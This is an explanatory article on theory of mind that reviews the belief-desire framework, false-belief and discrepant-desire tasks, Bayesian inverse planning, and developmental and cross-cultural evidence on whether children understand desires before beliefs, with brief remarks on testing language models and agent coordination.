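# Theory of mind in large language models: beliefs, desires and the evidence from child development

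## What is theory of mind, and what do beliefs and desires each contribute to it?

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to oneself and others. People use it constantly, mostly without noticing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. Psychologists have studied theory of mind mainly in young children and apes. Researchers have recently given the same kinds of test to large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

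The term "theory of mind" comes from research on chimpanzees. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and have to be inferred, and because the inferences can be used to predict what others will do. In this sense, a four-year-old can have a theory of mind without being able to state any of it.

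Their main subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched four short videotapes of a person in a cage trying to get at bananas that were out of reach: overhead, outside the bars, behind a box, or behind a box weighed down with cement blocks. The trainer froze the last five seconds of each tape, offered Sarah two photographs, one showing a solution, and left the room to avoid giving her cues. She chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks.

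Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah attributed both a purpose (he wants the bananas) and some knowledge (he knows how to get them) to the actor. But they also described a simpler explanation, which they called empathy. Sarah might have understood the actor's purpose and then chosen what she would do in his place, without considering what he knew. In that case, her theory of mind would be restricted to purpose. Both explanations fit the results of this first experiment, and much of the later research has tried to distinguish them.

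### Beliefs, desires and direction of fit

Suppose Anna opens the left-hand drawer in her kitchen. The everyday explanation is that she wants tea and believes it is in that drawer. The explanation needs both the desire, which gives her a reason to open a drawer at all, and the belief, which gives her a reason to choose this drawer over the one on the right. Philosophers and psychologists call this way of explaining action belief-desire psychology. It also works for prediction, since anyone who knows what Anna wants and where she thinks it is can tell which drawer she will open.

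A belief represents how the world is, and it is true or false. A desire, in the broad sense that includes preferences and goals, represents how an agent wants the world to be, and it is fulfilled or unfulfilled. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit", because a belief has to change when it does not match the world, whereas the world has to change to match a desire. Steglich-Petersen and Michael cite Elizabeth Anscombe and John Searle for this idea in *Why Desire Reasoning is Developmentally Prior to Belief Reasoning*.

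If Anna's drawer turns out to hold only coffee, her belief that it held tea was false and she should drop it. Her desire for tea is unfulfilled but not mistaken, so she can keep it and go to the shop. Likewise, if Anna believes that the tea is on the left and her flatmate Ben believes that it is on the right, at least one of them is wrong, but neither is wrong if she wants tea and he wants coffee.

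Psychologists call "Anna wants tea" a first-order attribution because it attributes a mental state about the world. "Ben thinks Anna wants tea" is second-order because it attributes a mental state about another person's mental state. Beliefs and desires can occupy either layer. For example, Ben may want Anna to think that the tea has run out, and this desire can lead him to deceive her. Premack and Woodruff gave the example "Mary knows that John thinks he will win", and estimated that about four such steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

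### The false-belief task

Correctly predicting what someone will do is weak evidence that an animal or a child attributes beliefs at all, as Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, and other commentators on the chimpanzee paper pointed out. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, give the example of an observer who knows that chocolate is in a basket and sees someone looking for food. The observer may expect that person to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there, and be right without having thought about anyone's mind.

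The test needs a false belief because a true belief matches the facts, so an observer could predict the other person's action from the facts alone. When the belief is false, the facts and the belief lead to different predictions.

Wimmer and Perner (1983) built the first such test and gave it to children aged three to nine. In their story a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue box and goes out to play. While he is away his mother moves it to a green box. Maxi comes back wanting his chocolate, and the child has to say where he will look. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) simplified the procedure so that they could use it with autistic children. Theirs, the Sally-Anne test, became the standard version:

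1. The experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally, who has a basket, and Anne, who has a box, and checks that the child knows which is which.
2. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves.
3. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The child sees this happen.
4. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble.
5. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to make sure that a wrong answer does not come from losing the thread of the story.

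The correct answer is the basket. A child who says "the box" has given the marble's real location. In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 typically developing children answered correctly, as did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome but only 4 of 20 autistic children. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children around the world go from consistently wrong to consistently right, usually in the preschool years.

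This design tests only the understanding of belief, because every child can see that Sally wants her marble. To test desire attribution, researchers can use a discrepant-desire task, in which nobody is misinformed but the other person likes something that the child does not. As with the mismatch in beliefs, the difference in preferences prevents the child from answering correctly by simply reporting her own preference. Most developmental psychologists hold that children master discrepant-desire tasks before false-belief tasks.

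Bloom and German objected to using the false-belief task as the measure of theory of mind. To answer correctly, a child must follow two characters, remember two locations, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, and understand that the question is where she *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a "false photograph" task, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child must say what the photograph shows. Nobody in that task has a false belief. So a three-year-old who fails the Sally-Anne test may have trouble with beliefs, with setting aside the present state of things, or with both. Failure also doesn't show that the child attributes no mental states, since much younger children already attribute goals to others. A pass is more informative. Bloom and German wrote that success by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be big news.

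### Inferring beliefs and desires from actions

The false-belief task supplies the mental states and asks for the action. In ordinary life the observer more often sees the action and has to work out the mental states. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat this as planning run backwards. A planner starts from beliefs and goals and arrives at an action. An observer assumes that the other person plans in a roughly rational way, sees what she did, and asks which beliefs and goals would have led her to do it. The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule:

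$$P(b,d \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b,d)\,P(b)\,P(d)$$

Here *b* is a belief, *d* a desire and *a* the action. The left side is the probability that the agent has this belief and desire, given what she did. On the right, P(*a* | *b*, *d*) is the probability that someone with that belief and desire would act this way, while P(*b*) and P(*d*) are the observer's estimates of how likely each was before seeing the action. Multiplying P(*b*) by P(*d*) assumes that the belief and the desire are independent before the action is seen. ∝ means "proportional to". The observer works out the product for every possible pair, then divides each by the total so that the results add up to one.

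Anna wants either tea or coffee, and she believes either that the tea is in the left drawer and the coffee in the right, or the reverse. She is slightly absent-minded, so with probability 0.9 she opens the drawer she believes holds what she wants, and with probability 0.1 she opens the other one. She opens the left drawer. The table gives the observer's conclusions when all the prior probabilities are equal, and when the observer is already 95% sure that Anna believes the tea is on the left.

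| Anna believes | Anna wants | Chance that she opens left | Result, equal priors | Result, 95% sure of "tea left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea left, coffee right | tea | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.855 |
| tea left, coffee right | coffee | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| coffee left, tea right | tea | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| coffee left, tea right | coffee | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.045 |

With equal priors, the two rows in which Anna wants tea add up to 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, the same probability the observer started with. Watching her has taught the observer nothing about which drink she wants, only that she probably wants whichever drink she believes is on the left. In the last column, the tea rows add up to 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. The observer can now infer her desire fairly well from the same action, because the observer already had a good idea of her belief.

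The same arithmetic applies to inferring beliefs. An observer who was 95% sure that Anna wanted tea, but had no idea where she thought it was, would end up 86% confident that she believed it was on the left. In practice, observers tend to find beliefs easier to estimate than desires, because they can look in the drawers themselves and assume that Anna knows what they know. Steglich-Petersen and Michael describe a similar shortcut when someone watches another person open a cookie jar. The observer attributes only a desire for cookies to that person and relies on his own belief that there are cookies in the jar. They note that this works as long as the two people share the relevant beliefs.

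When they do not, an observer who uses the shortcut will be confident and wrong. Suppose Ben swapped the contents of the drawers while Anna was out, so that the tea is now on the right. She comes home and opens the left drawer. An observer who saw the swap and is 95% sure that Anna knows about it will give a probability of 0.86 that she wants coffee. In fact she wants tea and has a false belief about where it is. Someone who cannot keep track of Anna's belief will therefore get her desire wrong. An observer can infer a desire from a single action like this one only if the relevant beliefs are shared or the observer has some other way of knowing them.

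The same action can fit several combinations of beliefs and desires. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, a student who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have wanted a book and wrongly believed that the library was open. Or he may have been almost sure that it was closed but needed the book so badly that he went anyway, since a stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief. If he is carrying a book that is due back the next day, he may have known that the library was closed and come to use the drop box. The paper argues that actions still usually point more directly to desires than to beliefs. When someone reaches for a glass, the movement shows that she wants it, but no movement shows as plainly what she thinks is in it.

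A second action can break the tie and let the observer infer both Anna's desire and her initial belief. Suppose the observer again starts with equal priors, and Anna opens the left drawer, sees tea, closes it and opens the right one. After seeing the tea, she knows where both drinks are, so her second choice reflects only her desire. If the same 0.9 rule governs that choice, the observer should be 90% confident that she wants coffee and 82% confident that she at first believed, falsely, that the coffee was on the left.

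Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people reason in roughly this way. Participants watched an animation of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck from his door. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had believed the Mexican truck would be in the far spot, although no Mexican truck appears in the animation.

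The model in that study extends the formula above with terms for what the agent can see from each position and how seeing it changes his beliefs. Across 73 scenarios, its predictions correlated at 0.91 with people's judgements of desire and at 0.78 with their judgements of belief. The researchers then removed false and uncertain beliefs from the model, so that the agent always knew where the trucks were. The correlation fell to 0.72 for desires and to about zero (−0.02) for beliefs. When people judged what the student wanted, they evidently took into account that he might be wrong about what was behind the building.

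The evidence for beliefs alone is weaker. A simple rule based only on which way the student moved, with weights fitted to the data, predicted judgements of belief about as well as the full model (0.77), though it was the worst of all at predicting judgements of desire (0.62). The judgements came from sixteen people, and the grid world contained only a few things to want or have false beliefs about.

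### Language models, agents and coordination

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. Because the model takes in and produces text, researchers usually test its theory of mind with written stories. They may give it the Sally-Anne story and ask where Sally will look. Current models answer the classic version correctly. Theory of mind concerns a model's ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, which is a separate matter from whether it has any of its own.

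A language-model agent is a language model that takes actions over many steps. Software gives the model a task, carries out the actions it chooses, such as running a program or sending a message, and returns the results so the model can choose its next action. The agent may work with people or other agents.

Agents coordinate when each chooses actions that fit with what the others are doing. *Too many cooks*, a paper on artificial agents in simulated cooking-inspired problems, divides this into two levels. The agents must decide who works on which part of the meal, including when to work together on one part and when to split up, and they must fit their individual movements together. They cannot talk to one another. Each uses inverse planning to infer what the others intend and chooses its own job accordingly.

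A cook who sees a partner walk towards the tomatoes can infer that the partner means to chop them, and start on something else. Like the inference about Anna's drawer, this assumes that the partner knows where things are. If the partner wants the onions and doesn't know that someone has moved them from that spot, the cook will wrongly leave the tomatoes to the partner. Language-model agents can often message a partner to ask, but an agent that takes its partner's knowledge for granted has no reason to.

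## Do children understand desires before beliefs?

Most developmental psychologists think children understand desires before beliefs. On this asymmetry view, children can predict what someone will do from what she wants well before they can predict it from what she believes. The age at which children first seem to understand desires depends heavily on the method. It is under a year if the researcher measures where infants look, about eighteen months if the children respond by handing over food, and nearly three years if they answer questions about a story. So a desire test that one-year-olds pass and a belief test that three-year-olds fail do not by themselves show that desires are understood first. The most informative studies give the same children two tasks that differ only in whether the child has to reason about a desire or a belief.

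### Infants and goals

Woodward (1998) showed infants of five and nine months a person reaching for one of two toys. She repeated the reach until the infants were used to it, then swapped the toys' positions. The hand now either moved to a new place to take the same toy or repeated its old movement and took the other toy. The infants looked longer when the hand took the other toy, even though that movement was familiar. According to *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict*, which reviews the experiment, the effect was weaker at five months, and infants did not show it when a mechanical grasping device replaced the hand.

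Psychologists usually take longer looking as a sign that something has violated an infant's expectations. If so, infants register what a person is reaching for as well as where she is reaching. It is less clear whether they attribute a desire to her, because they can see the hand, the toy and the movement between them. In *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) raised this problem about one-year-olds who hand over a toy when someone gestures for it. The gesture visibly points at the toy, so the infant can respond correctly without supposing that the person wants it.

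The longitudinal study *Testing the stability of theory of mind* found no link between infants' processing of object-directed actions, a measure of how well they follow goals, and their later performance on theory of mind tasks. The paper advises caution about this result, partly because the children as a group performed at chance on two of the false-belief measures.

### Broccoli and crackers

Repacholi and Gopnik designed a test in which an experimenter asked for food when nothing visible showed which food she wanted. Children aged 14 and 18 months were given a bowl of Goldfish crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli, and had 45 seconds to taste both. As expected, 93% preferred the crackers. The experimenter tasted each food herself, showing disgust at one ("Eww!") and pleasure at the other ("Mmm!") for about ten seconds each. She then held out her hand, palm up, midway between the bowls and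 asked, "Can you give me some?"

For half of the infants she had the usual taste and liked the crackers, and for the other half she liked the broccoli. The experiment needs both conditions because a group of infants will do well in both only if they take account of what she likes. When she likes broccoli, an infant who gives it to her may only be keeping the crackers for himself. When she likes crackers, an infant who gives them to her may assume that everybody likes what he likes.

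| Age | Experimenter liked | Infants who gave food | Gave the food she liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | crackers | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| 14 months | broccoli | 8 | 1 (12.5%) |
| 18 months | crackers | 29 | 22 (76%) |
| 18 months | broccoli | 26 | 18 (69%) |

The 18-month-olds did about equally well whether or not the experimenter shared their tastes. The 14-month-olds mostly offered crackers (20 of 26), whichever food she had liked. Psychologists often cite this difference as a change from an egocentric view of desire to an understanding that tastes differ. *The Child as Econometrician* builds a mathematical model of how children learn preferences and treats this change as something to explain.

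However, the evidence that 14-month-olds are egocentric comes from few infants. Only 26 of the 81 younger infants handed over any food, compared with 55 of the 78 older ones, and only eight of those 26 were in the condition that tests the claim, where the experimenter liked broccoli. The younger infants were also more likely to give nothing when she liked broccoli (81%) than when she liked crackers (54%). Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that her taste unsettled some of them, because they had noticed that it differed from their own but did not know what to make of it.

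The result for the 18-month-olds is firmer, but it comes mostly from the older half of the group. Repacholi and Gopnik split the group at its median age, about 18.3 months. With the broccoli-loving experimenter, the older half made errors 8% of the time and the younger half 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

The toddlers might have succeeded without attributing a desire to the experimenter. They might have remembered which food made her smile and offered it to see the smile again. Repacholi and Gopnik reply that the younger infants could have done the same and did not, and that the infants found the disgusted face more entertaining anyway. Toddlers might also treat broccoli as simply good for the experimenter and crackers as good for themselves, without understanding that wanting depends on a person's own point of view.

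Six 18-month-olds also teased the experimenter by holding out food and then snatching it back. They did this only with crackers, and only when the experimenter liked crackers too. They seem to have known what she wanted but been unwilling to give it up.

### Comparing desire and belief in the same children

The broccoli experiment did not test whether children understand beliefs. *From simple desires to ordinary beliefs* (Wellman and Woolley, 1990) compares children's understanding of desires and beliefs in two experiments with slightly older children, who could answer questions about stories.

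The first experiment tested children's understanding of desire alone. Sixteen children, with an average age of two years and ten months, heard stories about cardboard characters. In one, Sam wants to find his rabbit and take it to school. The rabbit may be in the shed or in the garden. He looks in the garden and finds a dog. The children had to say whether he would look in the shed next or go to school. In other stories, the character finds what he wanted or finds nothing. In a separate set, the children had to say whether the character was happy or sad.

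Thirteen of the sixteen children answered at least five of the six questions about actions correctly, and thirteen did the same for the six about feelings. The most informative stories came in pairs. In one pair, Sam wanted a rabbit and Johnny wanted a dog, but both found a dog. A child who thought that dogs make people happy, whatever they wanted, would give the same answer for both characters. The children answered correctly for both characters in 69% of the pairs about actions and 72% of the pairs about feelings, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

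A child in that experiment might still have taken on the character's wish and reported what he himself would do. The second experiment closed off this explanation by using desires that differed from the child's own, and it added beliefs that differed from the child's own:

- In the desire task, the children at Betsy's school can do puzzles in the classroom or play with sand in the playground. The child says which she would prefer. The experimenter then says that Betsy wants the other, and asks what Betsy will do.
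- In the belief task, Sam's puppy may be in either of two places. The child says where she thinks it is. The experimenter then says that Sam thinks it is in the other place, and asks where Sam will look.

Each child heard three stories of each kind. Seventeen of the 20 children (85%) were right on all three desire stories, but only nine (45%) were right on all three belief stories. Nine children passed the desire set and failed the belief set, and only one did the reverse. This comparison is the best evidence in the study because it compares each child's answers on two tasks that have almost the same form.

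These children were exactly three years old on average, and ranged from two years nine months to three years three months. Steglich-Petersen and Michael call them two-year-olds, and Wellman and Woolley do the same in their abstract. Wellman and Woolley explain that they use "2-year-olds" and "3-year-olds" as convenient shorthand for a sequence, and that they expect many children to begin to understand belief in the months just before their third birthday. The label matters when someone uses the 45% to show what two-year-olds cannot do, because some of the children were already three.

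The children answered 73% of the individual belief stories correctly, which is better than chance, compared with 93% of the desire stories. And 45% of the children got all three belief stories right, whereas a child who guessed throughout would do so only one time in eight. The experiment therefore shows that children of about three do clearly better on desires than on beliefs, but it doesn't show that they have no idea of belief.

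Wellman and Woolley also tried a harder pair of tasks, in which children saw magic markers in both a desk and a toy box. In the desire task, the children heard only that Jill wanted markers, so either place was a sensible prediction for where she would look. In the belief task, they heard that Bill thought there were markers only in the desk, so he should look there. In both tasks, the children split their predictions about evenly between the two places. Wellman and Woolley took this as success on the desire task and failure on the belief task.

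With this pair, a child who understands Jill's indifference gives the same pattern of answers as a child who is guessing. Wellman and Woolley point out that the same children chose correctly 96% of the time when a desire story had one right answer, so they were not guessing at desire stories in general. They had no such check for the belief version, and they concede that the children may have answered it at random.

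Their explanation is that young children have a "simple desire psychology". To predict where Jill will look for something, they combine her desire with their own knowledge of where the thing is, as in the cookie-jar example. This shortcut lets a child explain much behaviour. But a child with only a desire psychology cannot understand why two people who want the same thing would look in different places.

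### A scale from desires to hidden emotions

In *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Wellman and Liu (2004) first pooled earlier experiments that compared children's understanding of different mental states, such as desire and belief, or ignorance and false belief. They then gave seven tasks to 75 children aged from two years eleven months to six and a half. Five of the tasks make up the scale that psychologists now use and that researchers have adapted for language models. The table lists these five from easiest to hardest for children in North America and Europe.

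| Task | Situation | What the child has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse desires | The child prefers one of two snacks, and a character prefers the other | Which snack the character will choose |
| Diverse beliefs | The child thinks something is in one place, a character thinks it is in another, and nobody reveals the truth | Where the character will look |
| Knowledge access | The child sees what is in a closed container, and a character has not looked inside | Whether the character knows what is in it |
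| False belief | A familiar container holds something unexpected, and a character has not looked inside | What the character thinks is in it |
| Hidden emotion | A character feels one thing but has a reason to show another | How the character feels, and how he tries to look |

*The Theory of Mind Scale* (Success for Kids with Hearing Loss, 2014) reproduces the script for the first task. The experimenter shows the child a toy figure called Mr. Jones, who wants a snack, and drawings of a carrot and a cookie. The experimenter asks which snack the child would like best, then says that Mr. Jones likes the other one and asks the child to predict which he will choose.

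A scale like this is meant to hold for individual children as well as on average. If the order is right, a child who passes the false-belief task should also pass the three tasks above it in the table.

The two tasks at the top, diverse desires and diverse beliefs, give the fairest comparison between desire and belief. They have the same structure as Wellman and Woolley's stories about Betsy and Sam. In both tasks, another person's desire or belief differs from the child's, but the child doesn't know that anyone is mistaken. In the false-belief task, the child also has to set aside what they know to be true. Comparing diverse desires with false belief therefore shows a larger gap than comparing diverse desires with diverse beliefs.

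Children still do better on desires than on beliefs in the fairer comparison. In *Children's belief- and desire-reasoning in the temporoparietal junction*, a brain-imaging study, eleven children answered 90.3% of diverse-desires questions correctly but only 62.3% of diverse-beliefs questions. They also answered 87.9% of control questions about physical facts correctly, so the format alone doesn't explain why the belief questions were hard.

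Parents report a similar order. Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021), in *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, asked the parents of more than 900 children under four whether their child showed various kinds of social understanding. From the answers, they estimated that half of children understand at 28 to 29 months that other people may have different desires, for example that someone else might like broccoli. About six months later, at 34 to 35 months, half understand that other people may have different beliefs, for example that a sister might think cats are the best animal.

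The same survey matches the rest of the scale less closely. According to parents, half of children understood at 26 to 27 months that someone else may lack information, slightly before they understood that people can have different desires, although knowledge access is the third step of the scale. If the threshold is three-quarters of children, desires come first again, at 32 to 33 months against 36 to 37. Parents may also be judging from a few memorable episodes. They place the understanding tested in the broccoli experiment about ten months later than Repacholi and Gopnik observed it in the laboratory.

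### What changes across cultures

The order of the scale varies between countries. Children in the United States and Australia typically understand that two people can hold different opinions (diverse beliefs) before they understand that someone can be ignorant (knowledge access). *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* (Wellman et al., 2006) compared 140 children in Beijing with 135 English-speaking children in those two countries and found a largely common sequence. The main difference was that the Chinese children understood knowledge access before diverse beliefs. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children in Japan and Singapore show the same reversal, and Hoicka and colleagues add Turkey.

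*Culture and the sequence of steps in theory of mind development* reports that Iranian children, like Chinese children, understood knowledge access before diverse beliefs, so this pattern is not limited to East Asia. Iranian and Australian children did not differ in how much of the scale they had mastered overall. Children with siblings progressed faster in Australia but not in Iran.

The usual explanation is that children learn first what the adults around them talk about. Chinese parents talk to their children more about knowing and American parents more about thinking, and the Iranian study cites a culture that values acquiring knowledge, respecting elders and avoiding disputes. This is plausible, though comparisons between countries cannot rule out other differences between the children. Researchers also have to change the props to suit the place. In *Cultural variation in young children's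 social motivation for peer collaboration*, Stengelin, Hepach and Haun (2020) used nuts and candy for the scale's diverse-desires task in Germany and two communities in Namibia.

The two tasks that change places in the reversal both concern what someone knows or thinks, and the diverse desires task remains the easiest in both orderings. The reversal therefore contradicts part of the original scale, but not the claim that children understand desires first.

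Deaf children provide another test, because many of them grow up with much less access to conversation. Deaf children in the United States and Australia go through the five steps in the same order as hearing children. But those whose parents can hear often take until adolescence to reach steps that hearing children reach before school. This delay is shrinking as more of them receive cochlear implants early. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes the delay to missing out on talk about people's inner states. Apes and monkeys, which have no such talk, also appear to understand what others want, but it remains doubtful that they understand false beliefs.

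### "Want" before "think"

Children's own speech supports the same conclusion. Repacholi and Gopnik summarise Wellman and Bartsch's (1994) analysis of the words children use spontaneously. Some children use "want" to refer to an inner state from about 18 months. By their second birthday they talk about different people wanting different things. At around 30 months they begin to say that one person wants something that another does not. Bartsch and Wellman (1995) found that two-year-olds can also explain people's actions by their desires.

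Children start to say "think" and "know" not long afterwards. Wellman and Woolley cite work by Shatz and colleagues (1983), who found that children say "think", "know" and "forget" early in their third year but use them to refer to mental states only in the months just before they turn three. A count of words alone would therefore make the gap between desire and belief look too small. But a toddler who says "want juice" may only be asking for juice, so counting every "want" as talk about desire would make the gap look too large.

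Tardif and Wellman (2000) found that children learning Mandarin and Cantonese also talk about desires before beliefs, and researchers have observed the same order in sign language. Perner and colleagues (2003) found that German three-year-olds could describe an unfulfilled desire using a clause beginning with "that" before they could describe a mistaken belief. In German, both "want" and "think" can take this kind of clause, so the finding helps address the objection that sentences about beliefs might simply be harder to say. English is less useful for testing this because "she wants the cat to be in the bed" and "she thinks that the cat is in the bed" have different constructions.

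Children's speech is better evidence for the order in which they come to understand desires and beliefs than for the ages at which they do. In the broccoli experiment, almost 80% of the 18-month-olds did not yet use a word for desire, and those who did were no better at choosing the right food. Children evidently understand something about desires before they can talk about them, and the same may be true of beliefs.

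### Desires and beliefs about other minds

All of this evidence concerns first-order attribution, such as what Betsy wants or where Sam thinks the puppy is. Children begin to manage second-order false beliefs, such as what Ben thinks Anna thinks, at about five or six, and not all succeed until about eleven. If desires are generally easier to reason about than beliefs, they should be easier at the second order too.

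Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues (2025), in *Desires and beliefs*, studied second-order reasoning in 59 Italian children aged five to eight. They wrote eight stories, two for each combination of a true or false belief with a desire to get or avoid something. A child scored a point for a story only by correctly answering two control questions, including one about the characters' desires, and then the second-order test question. The table shows the average score out of two.

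| | Desire to get something | Desire to avoid something |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| False belief | 0.24 | 0.03 |

The children scored highest on stories in which the belief was true and the character wanted to get something, with averages of 1.30 for the second-graders and 0.58 for the preschoolers. Changing either feature lowered the scores sharply, and the researchers found no significant difference between stories with a true belief and a desire to avoid something and stories with a false belief and a desire to get something. They conclude that second-order reasoning follows the pattern earlier studies found in first-order reasoning, in which true beliefs are easier than false ones and wanting something is easier than wanting to avoid it.

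That pattern doesn't show that children understand desires before beliefs. Every story in the study contains both a belief and a desire, so no score measures understanding of desire alone. The study leaves open whether "Ben thinks Anna wants tea" is easier for a child to understand than "Ben thinks Anna thinks there is tea".

The very low scores also need careful interpretation. Bianco and colleagues report that the children performed below chance in three of the four conditions, but they take chance to be 50%, and a point required three correct answers. If each question had two possible answers, a child who guessed every answer would earn each point one time in eight and average 0.25 out of two. The score of 0.24 for false beliefs with a desire to get something would then be about what guessing produces.

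Most of the evidence for an early understanding of desire involves people who want to get something, such as a snack, a rabbit or a marker. Predicting what someone will do to avoid something can be harder. Suppose Anna wants to stay away from a spider. She thinks it is in the left-hand box, but it is really in the right-hand one. To predict that she will open the right-hand box, a child has to set aside where the spider is, work out where Anna thinks it is, and then choose the other box. Bianco and colleagues cite earlier research in which four-year-olds found stories about avoidance harder than the standard false-belief task. A child who easily predicts that Mr. Jones will take the carrot may therefore have trouble with other desires until well after she has begun to understand beliefs.

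## Do young children grasp desires as subjective, and could beliefs come just as early?

There are two objections to the view that children understand desires before beliefs, and either, if correct, would shrink or close the gap. Josef Perner, Johannes Roessler and Beate Priewasser, who defend the symmetry view, think other researchers have overestimated what toddlers understand about desire. On their account, children under about four can think about what is good for someone but not about what that person subjectively wants, and they acquire full concepts of desire and belief together. Other researchers think psychologists have underestimated what infants understand about belief, because infants in their second year seem to expect people to act on false beliefs.

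### What is good for whom

An adult might say that a hungry man walks to a cafeteria because he wants food. Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018) argue in *The practical other* that a young child can make sense of his walk from two facts: eating would be good for him, and the cafeteria has food. They call this "teleology" because it explains an action by its goal. The goal is a state of the world worth bringing about, so the child doesn't have to think about the man's mind.

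A child who reasons like this can pass most of the early desire tasks. In the broccoli experiment, she can think that broccoli is good for the experimenter and crackers are good for herself. *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs* (Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues, 2022) compares this to knowing that rotten meat is good for hyenas but not for humans.

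The account also explains why three-year-olds fail the false-belief task. They say Maxi will look in the green box because his chocolate is now there, which gives him good reason to go there. According to Perner and colleagues, children start to ask at about four what Maxi would have good reason to do if the chocolate were still in the blue box. This is counterfactual reasoning, and Perner and colleagues cite evidence that children make the same mistakes about counterfactuals as about beliefs. In one story, a mother puts sweets on a high shelf that her son can reach but her daughter cannot. The boy takes them to his room. Asked where the sweets would be if the girl had come instead, most children wrongly say the girl's room. When the mother mistakes the boy for the girl, most also wrongly say that she thinks the sweets are in the girl's room.

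This evidence concerns beliefs. To support their claim about desires, defenders of the symmetry view need cases in which thinking about what is good for each person is not enough. They looked for them in incompatible desires. Suppose Susi and Tom share a boat, and she wants it to go left while he wants it to go right. If a child thinks only about which outcome is good, going left would have to be both good and not good. To avoid this contradiction, the child has to see that going left is good from Susi's point of view and bad from Tom's. On the symmetry view, children cannot do this until they can also understand false beliefs.

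### Fat Cat, a shared boat and stolen beads

Moore and colleagues (1995) had three-year-olds play a jigsaw game against a puppet called Fat Cat. The missing pieces were in a red box and a blue box. In each round the experimenter turned over a card, and both players could take a piece from the box of that colour. At first they needed the same colour. Later the child needed one colour and Fat Cat the other, and the experimenter asked which colour Fat Cat wanted now and which the child had wanted the time before. Only 7 of the 20 children answered both questions correctly. Many said that Fat Cat wanted the same colour as they did. The children did as badly on these questions as on a false-belief task.

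Daxeder and Feichtinger (2003), in an unpublished study, got the same result. They also tested a version in which each player had a separate stack of cards, so both could get their wish even though they wanted different colours. Children did better in this version, which suggests that the incompatibility of the desires caused some of the difficulty.

The boat story comes from an unpublished student project by Lichtermann (1991). Two characters, either in one boat or in separate boats, wanted to go different ways at a river junction, and the river carried them both the same way. Three- and four-year-olds could say who was happy. When the experimenter then asked whether the other character was happy too, the children made many more mistakes if the characters had shared a boat. Their answers in that version also correlated closely with their scores on a false-belief task.

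Priewasser, Roessler and Perner studied competitive games in *Competition as rational action* (2013). Three children took turns throwing dice to collect beads, and whoever filled her stand first won. A player could take her beads from a common pot or poach them from another player. Poaching makes sense only to a child who understands that her rival also wants to fill a stand and that she herself has a reason to prevent it. Children who passed the false-belief test made two and a half times as many poaching moves as those who failed. According to the University of Warwick, where Roessler works, very few of the children who failed showed any tendency to poach, and they did not retaliate when others poached from them.

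### Simpler tests of incompatible desires

Children may have found the Fat Cat game and the boat story hard for reasons other than the desires involved. To work out which card Fat Cat wants, a child has to notice which piece he is missing, remember which box it is in, and infer the colour from that. In the boat story, a child might think the second character is happy just to be travelling with the first. In *“This way!”, “No! That way!”*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) simplified both tasks and gave the same children false-belief tasks.

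In their version of the boat story, the characters quarrelled aloud about where the boat should go. The experimenter asked 24 children, aged between three and three and a half, what each character had wanted and then whether each was happy or sad. An answer counted as correct only if the child was right about both characters, so guessing would score 25%. The children were right about the desires more than 80% of the time and about the feelings around half the time. Almost none of them did well on false beliefs. The children did no worse when the characters shared a boat than when they had one each, which contradicts Lichtermann's result.

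A child could answer the question about desires by repeating what each character had said. The second experiment made this harder. Two players shared a sticker book, and a marble rolling left or right decided which of two stickers went in. The players said which sticker they wanted, and the child had to work out where each wanted the marble to roll. Of 32 children, 19 were right about both players when watching two toy figures, and 18 when playing against a puppet themselves. Only 10 passed the false-belief task. The children's own involvement made no difference, although Moore and colleagues had blamed it for the poor results in their own game.

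The second experiment is less conclusive than these totals suggest. Twelve of the children had to hear the false-belief story again before they could answer basic questions about it, and only one of them passed the false-belief task. Of the other 20 children, 13 were right about the desires and 9 about the false belief, which was not a significant difference. The children were also not significantly better at saying how the two players felt than at the false-belief task.

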